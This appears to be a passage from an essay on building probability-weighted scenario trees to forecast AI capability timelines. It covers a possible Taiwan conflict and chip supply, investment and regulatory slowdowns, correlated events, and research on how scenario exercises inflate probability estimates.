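The median now shifts gradually as a higher risk of conflict reduces the baseline's probability. When each branch had a single date, all of the baseline's probability fell at month 20, which kept the median there. Now that the dates are spread out, half of the baseline's probability falls after month 20, so only about 41% of the total probability falls before it.

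The chance of arrival within 24 months falls by 15 points even if the risk of conflict stays at 10%, because arrival now takes longer than that in many baseline futures. A tree with one date per branch can therefore make a forecast look much more certain than it is. The conflict branch should probably have a wider range than the others, since nobody has seen how AI companies cope with losing most of their chip supply.

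### How likely is a conflict over Taiwan?

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Several sources give probabilities, but for different events and periods. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows the Polymarket price in late July 2026. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* gives undated odds from play-money traders, and Continuum Economics, a consultancy, publishes its own estimates. The last column of the table converts each figure to a 20-month period, assuming that the risk is the same every month and that Manifold's odds also date from late July 2026.

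| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Over 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrery (Polymarket) | Offensive to take any inhabited Taiwanese territory | To the end of 2027 | 13% | 15% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | 17% |
| Continuum Economics | Invasion or full blockade | 2027 | 10% | 16% |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Polymarket's question would resolve yes if China attacked a small inhabited island near the Chinese coast, even though that might not stop any chip shipments. A blockade without an offensive wouldn't count. Continuum Economics gives a separate 10–20% chance of a temporary quarantine by China's coast guard, perhaps of only one island. A forecaster should count a quarantine in the conflict branch only if it would seriously disrupt chip exports.

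US officials think the risk of a Chinese invasion before 2028 is falling. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026, gives two main reasons: an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials expect the risk to grow if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again. A week later, Michael DeSombre, the senior US diplomat for East Asia, said investors were overpricing the risk, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). He gave no figure, and because his job includes deterring China, he has reasons to sound confident that deterrence works.

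A late-2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, produced a much higher number. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 447 experts agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier, though only 21% agreed strongly. The 70% figure is the share of experts who agreed, so it can't go into a scenario tree as a probability. If every expert had put the chance at 55%, all of them might have agreed.

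History suggests a much lower figure. China hasn't tried to seize Taiwanese-held territory since the 1950s. One simple rule for events with no recent cases estimates the yearly chance as (events + 1) / (years + 2). With no events in 68 years, that is 1/70 a year, or about 2.4% over 20 months. But China couldn't have mounted a large invasion for most of that time, and it has since built up its forces, so a forecaster has good reason to go higher. The gap between 2.4% and the market's 15% depends on judgments about recent changes.

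The timing of a conflict matters as well as its probability. The tree assumes that any conflict slows AI from month 6, but a later one would leave fewer doublings to delay. If the slowdown starts in month m, the delay is

3 × (20 − m) months,

which is 42 months at month 6 but only 6 months at month 18. The average is 30 months if a conflict is equally likely at any time up to month 20. A 15% risk spread evenly over that period would therefore add 4.5 months to the mean, close to the 4.2 months that the tree's 10% adds. So 10% at month 6 is a fair simplification of the market odds. If the US officials are right, it is too pessimistic. Taiwan's election in January 2028 falls in month 14, and a conflict after that would delay this milestone by 18 months at most.

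### What a conflict would do to chip supply

Doubling every 16 months is a quarter of the baseline growth rate. By the proportional rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, compute growth would fall from a factor of 3.3 a year to about 1.35.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of the damage. In one, other chip manufacturers need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips. In the other, which the essay treats as far gloomier, global microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

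The length of the disruption affects the tree about as much as the probability of conflict does:

| Assumption about the conflict branch | Milestone reached | Mean of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 16-month doublings for 20 months, then 4-month doublings | 35 months | 23.3 months |
| 16-month doublings until the milestone | 62 months | 26.0 months |
| 32-month doublings until the milestone | 118 months | 31.6 months |

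The median is 20 months in every row. The 62-month figure assumes that chip supply doesn't recover for more than four and a half years, so it is pessimistic if the 20-month estimate is right. But catching up with TSMC's technology wouldn't by itself replace its output, and companies would have lost many months of chip deliveries by then.

The essay lists several things that could limit the harm to American companies. They would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. A blockade might also end in a deal, with the United States perhaps loosening its export controls to get Taiwanese chips moving again. That would speed up Chinese developers. The essay describes these thoughts as mostly speculation and calls for proper modeling by people who know more about the subject.

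### Acceleration, investment and regulation

By the same rule, the acceleration branch needs compute to grow about 4.9 times a year instead of 3.3. In the methods for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios, CFG, a European think tank, defines a government-backed race as one in which both the US and Chinese governments launch big projects, for example by investing more than $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming far-reaching partnerships with them. But $10 billion is only about 1% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI estimated for AI capital expenditure in 2026, so a race could easily meet CFG's definition without shortening the doubling time to three months. To justify this branch, the forecaster would need to expect governments to do something that private investors can't, such as approving power plants much faster.

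A slowdown in investment is plausible because much of the spending depends on future demand. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, roughly a tenth of AI capital expenditure. Revenue was growing fast, and the companies building data centres also earn money from other businesses, but investors who lost confidence in future demand could still cut spending quickly.

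An investment slump must roughly halve compute growth to belong in this branch. A fall in share prices would count only if it led companies to cancel or postpone orders. Even then, the effect would be delayed, so a crash in early 2027 might not slow the horizon's growth by month 6.

Similarly, a proposed US law affects the forecast only if Congress passes it, its rules take effect before the milestone, and they limit training or research. The forecaster should also decide beforehand whether the milestone refers to public or internal models, because a rule on releases would slow only the public trend.

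Investment and regulation share a branch here because the forecaster expects both to lead to eight-month doublings. This keeps the tree small, but the forecaster should also write down a probability for each, such as 10% for investment and 5% for regulation, so the branch is easy to update if Congress abandons a bill.

### When one event makes another likelier

The branches must be mutually exclusive, but a Taiwan conflict could also bring an investment slump or a government push for AI. Any future with a serious Taiwan conflict therefore goes into the conflict branch, whatever else happens. That branch's 16-month doubling time has to account for the conflict's likely effects on investment and government spending.

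Without this rule, a forecaster can easily count the same futures twice. Suppose an economist gives a 23% chance of an investment or regulatory slowdown, including slowdowns that a war would cause. The forecaster thinks that a conflict has a 10% chance and would cause such a slowdown 80% of the time. Eight of the economist's 23 percentage points then already belong to the conflict branch, so the slowdown branch should get only the other 15, because using all 23 would overstate the combined chance of a conflict or slowdown.

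Assuming that the two events are independent also gives the wrong answer. They would then happen together only 2.3% of the time (10% × 23%) instead of 8%, and the chance of avoiding both would be 69% instead of 75%. The assumption therefore makes at least one event look more likely, but both together look much less likely.

To limit the connections between events, CFG listed 25 possible drivers and narrowed them down to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It left out a disruption of Taiwanese chip supply because that could trigger a global economic crisis, slow the growth of compute and make an AI arms race more likely. For a forecast of the time horizon, these effects are a good reason to put Taiwan near the start of the tree and to estimate the other events separately with and without a conflict.

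Nine yes-or-no drivers can combine in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of scenario. It also dropped some that it considered plausible, to keep the number manageable. That works for scenarios meant to help policymakers prepare, but a forecaster who discards a plausible branch has to reassign its probability to other branches.

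AI progress can also change the chances of the events in the tree. CFG suggests that China might move against Taiwan as a last resort if it feared falling behind in AI. Suppose the forecaster raises the chance of conflict from 10% to 15% if AI progress is unusually fast. By May 2027, the horizon has been doubling every three months and is on course to reach the milestone at month 15. A conflict starting then would delay it to month 54. Ignoring the other branches, the mean is 18.9 months with a 10% risk of conflict and 20.9 months with a 15% risk. The forecaster would still expect the milestone earlier than before, but the extra risk cancels part of the gain.

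This also means forecasters can't safely estimate the political probabilities once and reuse them for every technical forecast. They should ask the geopolitical experts for two estimates of each probability, one assuming fast AI progress and one assuming slow progress.

### Listing scenarios can inflate their probabilities

The best-known evidence against scenario trees comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic forecasts over nearly 20 years. The experts he called foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily, were usually more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

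Foxes lost this advantage when Tetlock asked some of his experts to think through scenarios. Collins describes one example in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a question about whether Canada would break up, asked around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When experts answered the simple question, their probabilities added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the outcomes into combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. A detailed story makes it easy to imagine how an event could happen, and foxes are unusually willing to consider such stories.

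The exercise also made forecasts less accurate. Econlib (2006), an economics website, notes that it raised the probabilities experts gave to events that didn't happen, most of all among foxes who specialised in the topic. This is worrying for AI forecasting because an open-minded Taiwan specialist is the sort of person a forecaster would ask about the conflict branch.

In experiments published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a related problem. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible reasons that a car won't start, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw a tree with several major causes missing should have given much more probability to "all other problems", but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also gave a cause more total probability when the researchers split it into two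 branches.

The tree for AI is vulnerable to both effects. If the forecaster splits the slowdown branch into an investment slump, a compute cap and an electricity shortage, their probabilities may add up to more than the original 15%. The tree also has no branch for other events, such as an earthquake that closes Taiwanese chip factories or a new training method that greatly speeds up progress. The baseline has to cover them, although its four-month doubling time assumes that nothing important changes.

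### Which remedies work

Requiring the branches to add up to 100% is an obvious remedy, but scaling down an inflated set of probabilities doesn't necessarily restore the original ones. Suppose the forecaster's estimates for the three special branches grow in proportion until the whole tree adds up to 158%, while the baseline stays at 65%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives:

| Branch | Original | After inflation | Scaled back to 100% |
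|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 10% | 27% | 17% |
| Baseline | 65% | 65% | 41% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| Taiwan conflict | 10% | 27% | 17% |

The total is correct again, but the risk of conflict is still 17% instead of 10%, and the mean arrival time has risen from 26 to 30 months. Scaling would restore the original numbers only if every branch had grown by the same factor. Tetlock's results showed the same problem. According to Collins, the foxes' adjusted forecasts differed from their original answers and were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

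Correcting the totals seems to work better when a forecaster also averages several people's estimates. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a structured technique in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. It didn't make the analysts more accurate, and they still gave different probabilities when a hypothesis was broken into parts. But adjusting each person's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging them across people, reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. That figure is for both steps together, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to correcting the totals.

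Starting with base rates has stronger support. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report a large experiment in which Tetlock was a co-author. In 2011, they randomly assigned forecasters to one of two 45-minute courses or to no training:

- Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving exclusive outcomes a total above 100%.
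- Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, use base rates, average several estimates and extend trends.

Both courses improved accuracy over the first year, but probability training helped more (p = .026). Among people who worked alone, the average Brier scores on the doubled scale were:

| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
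| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These results are more favorable to scenarios than Tetlock's earlier results, perhaps because the course warned people about the usual mistakes. The experiment didn't test scenario trees on their own, since people could choose how to use what they had learned.

The evidence supports starting an AI forecast with the base rate for each event and a direct estimate of the chance that the milestone arrives by a certain date. The forecaster should write these down before defining the branches, which need a rule for overlaps and an explicit branch for everything else. If the finished tree disagrees with the direct estimate, the forecaster should look for the reason before trusting either number. For example, someone who first gave an 80% chance of reaching the milestone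 within 24 months should be able to explain why the tree with spreads gives only 60%.

Having different people invent the scenarios and assign the probabilities may also help. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of Metaculus propose combining scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting, an approach they describe as exploratory. A crowd that answers a plain question about a blockade, without reading a vivid story about one, might avoid some of the inflation of probabilities that Tetlock found.

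### Scenarios without probabilities at the Bank of England

The Bank of England avoids inflated probabilities by not assigning probabilities to its scenarios. After failing to foresee most of the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 review, Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which show bands of probability around a central forecast, and instead publish selected alternative scenarios alongside that forecast.

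In November 2024, the Bank set out three cases for inflationary pressure. It could fade as the effects of earlier global shocks wore off, fade only after a period of weak demand, or persist because companies and workers had changed how they set prices and wages. The Bank based its main forecast on the second case. In May 2025, it published two scenarios around its central forecast. In one, uncertainty held back spending and lowered inflation, and in the other, wages and prices kept inflation higher for longer.

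This approach suits a committee that sets interest rates. Unlike a fan chart, the scenarios show how the economy would behave under different assumptions. Members can disagree about which scenario is most likely and still discuss what each would mean for policy. They also meet again within weeks, so they can change course as data arrive.

But without probabilities, a reader can't calculate a mean or median, or tell whether the Bank considers a scenario remote or nearly as likely as its main forecast. Nobody can score the scenarios for calibration either. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre or fund a safety programme before AI reaches a milestone needs at least rough probabilities.

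A forecaster who can't justify choosing 10% over 20% as the probability of a Taiwan conflict can borrow part of the Bank's approach. The four conditional dates don't depend on that choice, so the forecaster can publish them with the assumptions behind each one, then give the overall mean as 26 months at 10% and 30 months at 20%. Readers with a better estimate of the risk can substitute it.
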